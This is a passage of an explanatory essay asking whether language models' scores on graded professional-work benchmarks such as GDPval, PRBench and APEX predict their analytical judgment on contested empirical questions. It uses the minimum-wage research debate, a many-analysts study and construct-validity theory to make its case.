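# Why strength on graded deliverables may not predict quality of open-ended analytical judgment

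## How professional work by AI models is graded

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write legal memos, build financial models and prepare tax returns. The companies that make these models and independent testing firms rank them by how well they do such work. The rankings are based on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks given to every model and scored numerically by a fixed method. People choosing a model often start with these rankings.

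In most benchmarks of professional work, someone with experience in an occupation writes a request like one a manager or client would send and attaches the files needed to do the work. A model then produces what the request calls for, such as a memo, spreadsheet or slide deck. A grader either compares the result with another version of the same work, often an expert's, or checks it against a rubric (a list of criteria fixed before grading, each worth a stated number of points). A graded deliverable is a finished piece of work that a grader scores in one of these ways.

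Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, includes an example task in which the model plays a touring band's sound technician and has to draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians. The plan must have icons for every amplifier, microphone and monitor speaker, lists of inputs and outputs along the top, and speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right. The work is fiddly, and a sound engineer could check nearly all of it against the request.

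### GDPval: an expert's preference

The stage plan comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks released by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The team looked at the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and chose the 44 mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. They recruited professionals with at least four years in the job (the average was 14) to write tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional made. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full set holds 1,320 tasks, each of which went through about five expert reviews, and the team published 220 of them.

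Scores come from the 220 public tasks. Another expert from the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For the 2025 results, the team collected three attempts by each model at each task and had three experts grade each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits (xAI's Grok occasionally named itself in its work). In each comparison, the model wins, ties or loses against the human professional. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, notes that the public leaderboard reports both the share of wins and the share of wins plus ties. A model with 35 wins, 13 ties and 52 losses can therefore appear as 35% or 48%.

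The main GDPval figure is a rate of expert preference. Experts do not score particular merits separately, so the figure does not show why they preferred one deliverable to another. Patwardhan and colleagues say that graders weigh structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. In their first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated at least as good as the human's, and it excelled at formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 excelled at accuracy and beat Claude on plain-text deliverables. In a further experiment, the team gave GPT-5 a long prompt that told it, among other things, to convert its files to images and check the layout before submitting them. This raised its win rate by five percentage points without any change to the model.

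Because expert grading is slow and costly, the team also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. A language model that scores or compares other models' answers is called an LLM judge. The team counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two grades as one minus the absolute difference between them. On this measure, the automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The judge comes close to the human figure, but that figure is modest, since two graders who chose between win and loss by coin toss would reach 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues call the automated grader experimental and still recommend human experts.

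The amount of detail in the prompts also bears on open questions. Reviewers rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning that the request told the model about as much as a professional would expect to be told. In a side experiment, the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled to work out what the task needed.

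### Rubrics: points for stated criteria

Rubric benchmarks replace the overall verdict with many small ones. The largest public example in law and finance is PRBench, from the data company Scale AI. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 for each task. A criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, with a weight from −10 to +10. Positive weights reward merits and negative weights punish faults. An LLM judge takes the criteria one at a time and marks each as met or unmet. The score for the answer is then

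score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

and the model's overall score is the average over tasks, or zero if that average is negative.

One of the published finance tasks shows the arithmetic. A user who works on a bank's cash reserves asks which early warnings to set, and which steps to take, so that the bank's liquidity ratio does not fall below the legal minimum in a market shock. The rubric has 17 criteria, all positive, with weights that add up to 124. One of them reads: "The response explicitly states that you should use prearranged secured borrowing." Suppose that an answer (an invented one) meets seven of the 17:

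| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the formula for the liquidity ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Defines a single point of failure | 10 | 10 |
| Gives at least three numerical warning triggers | 10 | 10 |
| Names all four steps that follow a warning | 10 | 10 |
| Lists at least three live figures to monitor | 8 | 8 |
| Recommends prearranged secured borrowing | 7 | 7 |
| Explains how to swap into better collateral | 7 | 7 |
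| Ten other criteria | 62 | 0 |
| Total | 124 | 62 |

The score is 62 ÷ 124 = 0.50. If the rubric had also included a penalty of −6 and the answer had incurred it, the score would have been 56 ÷ 124 = 0.45. In a weighted average, meeting many minor criteria can make up for missing major ones. An answer that misses all four ten-point criteria but meets the other thirteen earns 84 points, or 0.68. That is higher than the first answer's score, even though PRBench's scale reserves weights that high for things without which an answer is inadequate.

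Some benchmarks close this loophole with a stricter rule. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, a deliverable that passes every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material fabrication.

Rubrics also differ in how much of the answer they fix beforehand. Some rely on a reference answer, which is accepted as correct in advance so that a grader can check responses against it. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) presents a pure case of this approach. Its benchmark, APEX, was made by the company Mercor and covers the work of investment banking associates, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care physicians. It has 400 unpublished cases with about 15 pass-or-fail criteria each, and the score is the share of criteria passed, averaged over eight attempts. In a published sample task about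 a company takeover, an answer passes one criterion if it "calculates the Net IRR for LPs as 29.79%", the yearly return to the investors, with anything from 29.49% to 30.09% accepted. The other nine criteria in that task are also numbers. Such exact criteria work because the request specifies every assumption, including the order in which the parties get paid and the rounding.

Legal tasks leave more room for judgment, but their rubrics can still contain reference answers. In a PRBench task, a lawyer asks how to defend a client charged with wiretapping in New Hampshire for filming a police officer. An answer gets eight points for stating that the charge will probably be dismissed. It loses points for mentioning a court case that the rubric's author thought it was a mistake to raise. A careful answer predicting that the charge would survive would miss the eight points, regardless of the reasons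 it gave.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, goes furthest towards open questions. It contains 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each calling for a report of several pages. Experts wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task, weighted from 1 to 4, and marked three models' reports against them, producing 7,347 response-criterion pairs. One task is to write an investment memo on a fund that raises money for vaccination by selling bonds. The memo should cover, among other things, whether the fund has been a success and whether it could be a model for other causes. Informed people could differ on both points, but the sample criteria are narrower. An answer gets credit for stating that a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, and for calling vaccines "one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments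 in the world". Wang and colleagues class the vaccine criterion as reasoning, a category that makes up 63% of their criteria, yet a single sentence satisfies it, however good or bad the surrounding argument is. This is one criterion out of thousands, and others may require more.

In exchange, rubrics make it easier for graders to agree. Experts can agree more readily on whether a memo mentions a credit rating than on which of two memos is better. When three experts independently marked part of the ProfBench data, their agreement was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. PRBench reports lower agreement on a similar scale, with 0.59 between two experts and 0.60 between the experts and the model that became the judge. Akyürek and colleagues also asked new experts to review the criteria themselves, and they approved 93.9% of them. Because the reviewers voted only on the criteria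 they were shown, their approval is little evidence of whether the rubrics left out other considerations.

### The standings, then and now

Scores from 2025, though now dated, show that a model's rank can change from one benchmark to another. GPT-5 led ProfBench with 65.9% and APEX with 67.0%, while the best scores on PRBench were 51% in finance and 50% in law. Claude Opus 4.1 came first on GDPval, but on APEX it came last of the five models tested on both. The two benchmarks differ in the jobs they cover, the kind of output and the grading method, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. Rankings can also change between jobs within a single benchmark. On APEX, GPT-5.1 came second of ten models in law and ninth in investment banking, although Bencheck and colleagues call the order fairly consistent across jobs.

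By late 2026, GDPval was in use mainly outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch page for that model, gives no GDPval score among its professional benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the current ranking, GDPval-AA v2.1, keeps the 220 public tasks but uses a panel of LLM judges instead of human experts to compare deliverables in pairs. The results become Elo ratings, as in chess, where a gap in rating corresponds to an expected share of wins. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. The margin of error is about 26 points either way, and the ranges of the first six entries all overlap, so the ranking shows a leading group but no clear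 winner.

Results differ again on benchmarks that grade work against a rubric. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a set of 50 tax assignments in which an attempt passes only if it earns 95% of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, at 10.8% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes on 9.2%. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (November 23, 2026) reports recent PRBench scores of 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 40.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 66.0% for Noeri's own tuned model. These PRBench scores call for caution because Noeri's business is adapting freely downloadable models to its customers' work, so it is selling the top scorer. GPT-6.2 Sol's 40.2% is also well below what the best models of 2025 scored in the original study, so Noeri probably used different tasks or a different judge, and the two sets of scores do not form a trend.

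The choice of occupations also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and argues that AI will have the most effect in a few demanding fields. The paper's own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it, while no OpenAI model appears in the first fifteen entries of GDPval-AA v2.1.

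Artificial Analysis has given the leading place in its main index to a newer test, AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks in four simulated work settings. It grades three things separately, using a rubric for instructions, evidence and conclusions, and pairwise comparisons to decide which deliverable is better presented and which is more "thorough, analytically rigorous, and well-supported". It then combines the three results into one rating, but the separate grades let readers ask whether a model leads because of its analysis or its presentation.

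### From a ranking to a choice

Despite these complications, the tests improve on the exam questions that dominated earlier benchmarks. Their inputs resemble those of actual work. GDPval tasks, for example, come with up to 38 files, including spreadsheets, audio and engineering drawings. People who know the job write the tasks and criteria. Rubric scoring is also easy to repeat, because an LLM judge can mark every new model against the same criteria. On ProfBench, the judge's overall scores for three models came within about one percentage point of the human experts' scores. Someone who needs a stage plan, a takeover model or a tax return has good reason to consult a table of these scores, preferably one that covers that job.

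Other users may ask a model whether higher minimum wages reduce employment, or what a disputed set of medical trials shows. Experts who know the same studies disagree about such empirical questions, so nobody can write the reference answer in advance. The user has to rely on the model's analytical judgment, meaning its ability to frame the question, weigh conflicting evidence and reach a conclusion with suitable confidence.

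Whether a ranking on graded deliverables shows which model to trust with a question that has no reference answer depends on whether the two kinds of task put the models in the same order. If they don't, which is called rank disagreement, a user who relies on the ranking could choose the wrong model. There may also be a level gap, meaning that models as a group do worse on open questions, relative to human experts, than on graded deliverables. That would be a reason to trust all of them less, but the model at the top of the ranking could still be the best one to ask.

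## What analytical judgment is and why a rubric may miss it

Anyone who has to draw a conclusion from conflicting evidence makes the same few decisions, knowingly or not. Analytical judgment is the ability to make them well. The analyst has to

- choose the question that the evidence can answer, which may differ from the one asked;
- decide how far to trust each source;
- weigh findings that conflict and, if possible, explain why they do;
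- notice what is missing, such as studies that nobody published;
- set a level of confidence; and
- say what new finding would change the conclusion.

Analytical judgment is different from knowledge, clear writing, and following instructions. An economist can know every study on a topic and still give a weak one as much weight as a strong one. Clear writing makes a conclusion easy to follow, whether or not the evidence supports it. Following instructions matters most when the request leaves nothing to decide, but good judgment sometimes means telling the client that the request rests on a mistake. Judgment still depends on the other three abilities, since nobody can weigh a study they have never heard of. A model that knows more may therefore also judge better, and a test of one ability can partly measure the other.

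These decisions matter most for a contested empirical question, a question of fact on which informed experts who know the same evidence still disagree.

### Do minimum wages cost jobs?

Economists have argued for decades about whether minimum-wage increases reduce employment among low-paid workers. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) collected the published US studies, picked out each one's core estimates, usually with its authors' help, and found "a clear preponderance of negative estimates", meaning job losses. The evidence was stronger for teenagers, young adults and less-educated workers, and less one-sided for low-wage industries. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) reviewed 88 studies from North America and Europe and concluded that the effect on jobs is small.

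These conclusions partly answer different questions. A negative estimate means that some jobs disappeared, which could be ten or ten thousand. Dube and Zipperer therefore measure the size of the loss against the size of the raise:

own-wage elasticity = (% change in a group's employment) ÷ (% change in that group's average wage)

where the minimum-wage increase causes both changes. The median of their 72 published studies is −0.13. At that value, a law that raises restaurant workers' average pay by 10% cuts restaurant jobs by 1.3%, and low-paid workers as a group keep about 87% of what they would have gained with no job losses. For the 21 studies that cover low-paid workers broadly, the median is 0.02, or practically nothing.

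Many older reviews instead divided the change in jobs by the change in the legal minimum, which can mislead. In an example that Dube and Zipperer construct, the own-wage elasticity is −0.20 both for restaurant workers in one place and for shop workers in another. The older method gives −0.10 for the restaurant workers and −0.02 for the shop workers, because the same percentage increase in the minimum raised the restaurant workers' average pay five times as much.

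The reviews also cover different studies. By Dube and Zipperer's count, 19 of the 69 studies in Neumark and Shirley's data (28%) have a positive estimate, against 23 of the 56 published US studies in their own (41%). The two teams agree on the sign of 33 of the 36 studies they share, so nearly all of the gap comes from the studies they don't share. Only five of the 33 studies that Neumark and Shirley alone include are positive. Dube and Zipperer left out 31 of those 33 because the studies had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. This is a good reason, since it is hard to attribute a change in jobs to the law if a study doesn't show that the law raised pay. But the rule also removes a group of studies that mostly found job losses, and some authors may not have looked at wages. An analyst has to decide whether to exclude these studies, and that decision affects the answer.

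Studies can also be missing because of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish some results than others. *Publication Selection Bias in Minimum-Wage Research?* (2008), a meta-analysis by the economists Doucouliagos and Stanley, combines 1,474 estimates from 64 studies and finds no support for job losses after filtering out this bias. But it predates most of the newer research. Dube and Zipperer acknowledge some evidence of publication bias but do not correct for it.

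The dispute continues. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, applied research designs that Dube and colleagues had used to find little or no job loss. They argue that those findings depend on fragile choices. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) lists three: counting only jobs that pay close to the new minimum, dividing employment by population, and giving large states more weight. By City Journal's rough reading of the tables, different choices lead to a loss of around 1% of employment.

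Choosing whether to divide employment by population shows how hard such decisions can be. If people leave a state because a minimum wage increase put them out of work, dividing by the smaller population hides part of the job loss. If they leave because of housing costs, not dividing attributes a drop in employment to the minimum wage that it didn't cause. The data show some population decline after increases, but nobody has established why.

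On this evidence, a reasonable answer is that past US increases have probably eliminated few jobs relative to the pay they added. That answer warrants moderate confidence, and less if increases are proven to drive workers out of a state. A well-informed economist could still estimate higher job losses.

### Two memos and a rubric

Suppose a state legislator asks for a short memo on the question, and an expert writes a rubric with ten criteria worth one point each. The rubric and both memos below are invented, but the figures in the memos are real.

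Memo A:

> Minimum-wage increases reduce employment among low-paid workers. A minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay that the law allows. Standard theory predicts that employers will buy less labour when its price rises, although an employer with the market power to underpay its staff may keep them all. Economists disagree about the evidence. In Neumark and Shirley's review, 19 of 69 US studies had positive estimates, as did 23 of 56 in Dube and Zipperer's. That makes 42 out of 125, so two studies in three point to job losses. The evidence is stronger for teenagers. The state should phase in any increase and monitor youth employment.

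Memo B:

> Past minimum wage increases have probably eliminated few jobs relative to the pay they added, though this is less certain for increases larger than those studied. The share of positive estimates is 28% in Neumark and Shirley's review and 41% in Dube and Zipperer's, mostly because the two reviews include different studies. They read the studies they share almost identically. Most of the studies found only in Neumark and Shirley's review lack evidence that the law raised pay, so they deserve less weight. Publication bias also seems to exaggerate job losses, and an older analysis that corrected for it found no support for such losses. In the median published study, job losses cancel 13% of the potential pay gain. Proof that increases drive workers out of a state would point to larger losses.

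| Criterion (invented) | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a direct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Defines the minimum wage | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the textbook prediction of job losses | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why market power could prevent them | 1 | 0 |
| Cites a review from each side | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a figure from each review | 1 | 1 |
| Reports that economists disagree | 1 | 1 |
| Singles out teenagers | 1 | 0 |
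| Recommends a policy step | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions publication bias | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 |

Memo A wins easily on the rubric, but its main argument is unsound. Its total of 125 counts the 36 studies that appear in both reviews twice. It also gives a trivial job loss the same weight as a severe one, and a study with no evidence on wages the same weight as a study that has it. None of the ten criteria covers these faults. Each criterion is sensible on its own, and a legislator new to the subject might well want the definition and the recommendation that memo B lacks. The example proves only that a rubric can rank the worse of two memos higher, since a better expert might have written a better rubric.

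### Sadler's argument and the reply

The education researcher D. Royce Sadler doubts that better rubrics would be enough. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), he argues that no list can hold every quality that could matter in a complex piece of work, and that which qualities do matter depends partly on the work. A grader who keeps to the list has to ignore any unlisted strength or flaw, even a decisive one. Adding up separate scores is also a problem because qualities interact. For example, showing knowledge of publication bias adds little to a memo whose conclusion ignores it. Work that graders consider excellent can therefore get a mediocre total, and vice versa. Sadler prefers holistic grading, in which the grader judges the work as a whole and then gives reasons.

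*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, makes the milder claim that weighing, judgment and persuasiveness may be hard to assess with criteria fixed in advance. In one experiment in the survey, JudgmentBench, practising attorneys graded answers that the designers had produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' grades correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only 0.15 when they used rubrics. Nagl cautions that the designers created the levels by prompting a model, so all aspects of quality rose and fell together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. Rubrics are better suited to detecting that kind of difference.

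Holistic grading has its own serious weakness, which is that experts can judge the same work differently. In a 1968 study that Nagl also covers, 17 professors at American law schools graded the same set of essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. One expert may notice something a rubric leaves out, but another may notice something else, and few benchmarks can afford a panel of 17.

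Defenders of rubrics can reply that the example used the wrong criteria. A criterion can name a step of reasoning, and it can credit an argument whatever conclusion it supports. Nagl recommends both, along with separate scoring paths for defensible alternatives. German law already requires something similar of human examiners, who must not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong.

To try this on the memos, replace the five criteria that memo B failed with these:

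- explains why the two reviews' totals differ;
- gives some studies less weight and says why;
- reports the size of the effect;
- says which way publication bias shifts the result;
- names a finding that would change the conclusion.

Under the new rubric, memo A scores 4 and memo B scores 10. A third writer could argue that Dube and Zipperer's rule discards useful studies, conclude that job losses are larger, and still earn full marks. It is less clear whether an automated grader would award them, since according to Nagl nobody has yet tested one on legal answers that take an alternative path.

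So the reply is partly right, but the new criteria were easy to write because memo B already existed. Benchmark authors fix their criteria before they see the answers, and an expert writing in 2024 might well have left falling populations off the list. In that case, a writer who spotted the problem two years before Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez published their paper would have earned no points for it.

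Padding is harder to deal with. Suppose the writer of memo A adds a paragraph saying that the reviews include different studies, that those without wage data deserve less weight because they can't show that the law raised pay, that publication bias exaggerates the losses, that the median loss is small, and that evidence on migration could change the conclusion. The memo now meets all ten criteria, although its answer still comes from the faulty count and the new paragraph undermines that answer. The expert could add a criterion that the conclusion must follow from the weighing. But a grader would have to assess the whole argument to apply it, which would lose some of the easy agreement between graders that makes rubrics attractive.

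Nagl suggests a compromise in which up to a tenth of the points go to overall quality and the grader has to justify them in writing. On a ten-point scale, the padded memo A would then get 9 and memo B 10. That order is right, but the difference would disappear if memo B missed one minor criterion.

### Why competent analysts disagree

A rubric could avoid these difficulties by giving most of its points for the right conclusion, if experts could agree on one. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tested how far experts agree. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to examine the well-known hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of these researchers, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method.

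Every team received the same immigration figures for 31 countries and the same international survey, with six questions about what governments should provide. The teams began by reproducing part of a published study. They then designed their own tests, submitted a plan before running them, and reported whether the results supported the hypothesis. The organisers promised all of them co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody had a career reason to prefer a striking result.

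Seventy-one teams produced estimates from 1,253 statistical models, no two of which were identical. Slightly more than half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it.

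Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread using 107 decisions about data and methods that at least three teams had made. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion also explained only about a third of the variation in what teams concluded.

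Researchers dispute how large the disagreement was. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, less than a fifth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. With so much data, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) concede in *Reply to Mathur et al* that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They add that many teams had made the same mistake, concluding that the hypothesis was supported because their results were significant, even though the effects were tiny.

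Another criticism, made by Engzell (2023) in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, is that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and of support for social policy. He also argues that much of the variation lay within single teams' results, and he considers the data inadequate for a causal claim. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

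Politics might explain some of the disagreement. Borjas and Breznau (*Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, 2026) reanalysed the experiment and found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams because they had chosen different models. But Auspurg and Brüderl (*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, 2026) traced this result to a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. The link was no longer statistically significant once the error was corrected.

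Even after these criticisms, the experiment shows the risk of grading by conclusion. A rubric that used the majority view as its reference answer would have failed 35 of the 89 conclusions. Those 35 include the 12 that called the hypothesis untestable, which are the best conclusions if Engzell is right about the data. Some answers are still worse than others, and a grader doesn't need to know the true effect of immigration to fault a team that treated a tiny effect as strong support.

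### Hard cases for the definition

Analytical judgment is also needed for questions that have no reference answer today but will have one later. For example, official statistics will show whether California's fast-food restaurants employ fewer people at the end of 2027 than a year earlier, but answering that question now takes judgment. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good the judgment was, because someone who put the chance of a fall at 70% may have judged well even if employment rises.

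The eventual job count would also leave the causal question open. California introduced a $20 minimum wage for many fast-food workers in 2024, and economists still disagree about its effects. In *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) reports own-wage elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26, depending on the data and method. A 2025 paper by Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues put the fall in fast-food employment at 2.7%, according to The Sling, a blog critical of that finding.

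A question is better called contested only when a substantial share of the relevant experts disagree and can point to evidence. A few scientists deny that human activity is warming the climate, but if a few dissenters were enough, hardly any question would count as settled. The boundary isn't sharp, and recognising which side a question falls on is part of judgment. A memo that gave both sides of the climate question equal space would be wrong, even though it would look balanced. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that people can use contradictory results to suggest that scientists have reached no consensus, a tactic long used to delay climate regulation. More specific questions, such as how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause, can remain open even when the main one is settled.

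Other questions mix fact with values. Whether a state should raise its minimum wage depends partly on how employment responds to higher wages, which the own-wage elasticity measures. Dube and Zipperer show that low-paid workers as a group earn more after an increase whenever this elasticity is above −1. They class job losses as small at most when it is above −0.4, but acknowledge that such labels are partly subjective. At −0.3, a law that raises the group's average pay by 10% reduces its employment by 3%. Someone who thinks that losing a job is far worse than missing a raise could accept all these figures and still oppose the law. Analytical judgment includes estimating the effect, deciding how confident to be in the estimate, and separating the factual part of the question from the rest. A rubric that gave points for recommending the increase would be grading the writer's values.

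## When a test score supports a conclusion about another ability

A GDPval score measures how well a model did on 220 tasks. Even if the score is accurate, someone who infers from it that the model would weigh a set of medical trials well could still be wrong. Psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score supports a conclusion about the ability the test was meant to measure.

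In a 1955 paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Since researchers can't check an anxiety questionnaire against the anxiety itself, they would derive predictions from a theory of the trait and test those. For example, if a questionnaire measures anxiety, people's scores should rise before an exam, agree roughly with a clinician's impression, and have little to do with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, something is wrong with the test or the theory. On this view, researchers validate a particular inference from a test's scores rather than the test itself.

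The same score can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. For example, GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions that people often describe as PhD-level. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says in an Epoch AI podcast that he is pretty sure models with high scores on it can answer similar questions. Concluding that they can do a PhD scientist's job requires separate evidence.

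Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* defines a test as valid for an ability if differences in that ability cause the differences in scores. Its example is a coding benchmark whose problems come from the web. The scores are real and reproducible, but models differ in how many solutions they have memorised, so a high score doesn't show that a model can code. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, points out that a test can give consistent scores while missing much of the ability it is meant to measure.

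### Messick's two threats

In 1995 the psychologist Samuel Messick described two general ways in which a test can fail to support a conclusion about an ability. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability, as when a driving test includes no motorway driving. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the ability. For example, a maths exam full of long word problems penalises slow readers, and a careless hint in a multiple-choice question rewards people who are good at spotting hints.

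Graded deliverables leave much of analytical judgment untested. The task's author has usually chosen the question and much of the evidence already, and those are some of the hardest decisions. Such detailed requests suit a test of office work. Exact numerical criteria like those in APEX also don't let a model show that it knows how uncertain it should be. Graded deliverables do still test some judgment. A valuation memo, for example, may require a model to decide which of two inconsistent spreadsheets to believe, and a model that believes the wrong one will probably lose points.

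Score differences unrelated to judgment are easier to find. A layout-checking prompt raised GPT-5's GDPval win rate, but there is no reason to think it made the model better at weighing evidence. A model that struggles to open a file will do badly however well it reasons. Both effects weaken the inference from GDPval scores to judgment, but they don't make GDPval a worse test of professional work, because a client who orders a slide deck wants it to open and to look good.

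Neither threat necessarily changes the ranking of the models. If every model gained equally from better layout, the ranking would stay the same. It can change only if models differ in the irrelevant skill, or if the models best at the tested part of the ability are not the best at the untested part. The early GDPval results suggest one such difference, since Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at formatting and GPT-5 at accuracy.

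### How benchmark makers handle validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. The team collected 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the paper's claims. These answers involve some interpretation. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

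Almost every paper had a weakness. While 78% defined the ability they tested, nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has several accepted definitions or no clear one. Tasks came entirely from whatever data was easy to get in 12% of the papers, and partly in another 27%. Exams that forbid calculators, for example, use numbers that are easy to multiply, so a benchmark built from them can't predict how a model performs on harder ones. Only 16% of the papers used error margins or statistical tests to compare models, 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

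Two of the eight recommendations correspond to Messick's threats. Bean and colleagues advise test authors to choose tasks that represent the whole range they care about, and to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required format. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, and consider the test generally valid for school maths, though some models had probably seen the questions. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

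The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it includes none of the benchmarks of professional work described earlier, which came out in 2025 or later. Some of its criticisms would not apply to them. For example, fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while GDPval consists almost entirely of them. But realistic tasks don't help show that a score predicts judgment. Evidence for that has to come from giving the same models both tests, a kind of comparison that two-thirds of the papers lacked.

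### Level gap and rank disagreement

Such a comparison can reveal two different problems, and people often use evidence of one to argue for the other. The table shows four invented models, whose work experts compare with a human professional's, first on deliverables and then on open questions. It gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model did at least as well as the professional. The last two columns show alternative results for the open questions.

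| Model (invented) | Graded deliverables | Open questions, result 1 | Open questions, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Birch | 55 | 35 | 60 |
| Cedar | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Elm | 45 | 25 | 55 |
| Average | 52.5 | 32.5 | 52.5 |

Under result 1, every model scores 20 points lower on open questions, which is a level gap. The ranking is the same, so a user who chose Alder because it scored best on deliverables still has the best model for open questions. Under result 2, the average score is the same for both kinds of task, so there is no level gap, but Alder drops from first place to last. This is rank disagreement, and a researcher who looked only at the averages would miss it. Real models could show both problems or neither.

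To establish a level gap, researchers need human experts to do both kinds of task, or another measure that means the same thing on both. Raw scores are not enough, because one rubric may be stricter than the other. For example, the best 2025 scores were higher on APEX than on PRBench, but this does not show which work was harder for the models relative to a human. Testing a handful of models is enough, and testing even one would show whether that model has a gap.

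Comparing how models rank on the two kinds of task requires no human baseline, although humans may still do the grading. The comparison needs results from the same model versions on both, enough models to show a pattern, and margins of error small enough to distinguish a real change in order from chance. If Alder's 60 and Birch's 55 each had a margin of six points, a reversal between them would be weak evidence of a real change.

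Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two tests as a correlation. A rank correlation of 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. In the table, the rank correlation between deliverables and open questions is 1 under result 1 and −0.4 under result 2. The level gap does not affect the correlation.

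### Why a low correlation can mislead

A weak correlation between models' scores on deliverables and their scores on open questions would not be enough to show that the two kinds of task call for different abilities, because it could have more mundane explanations.

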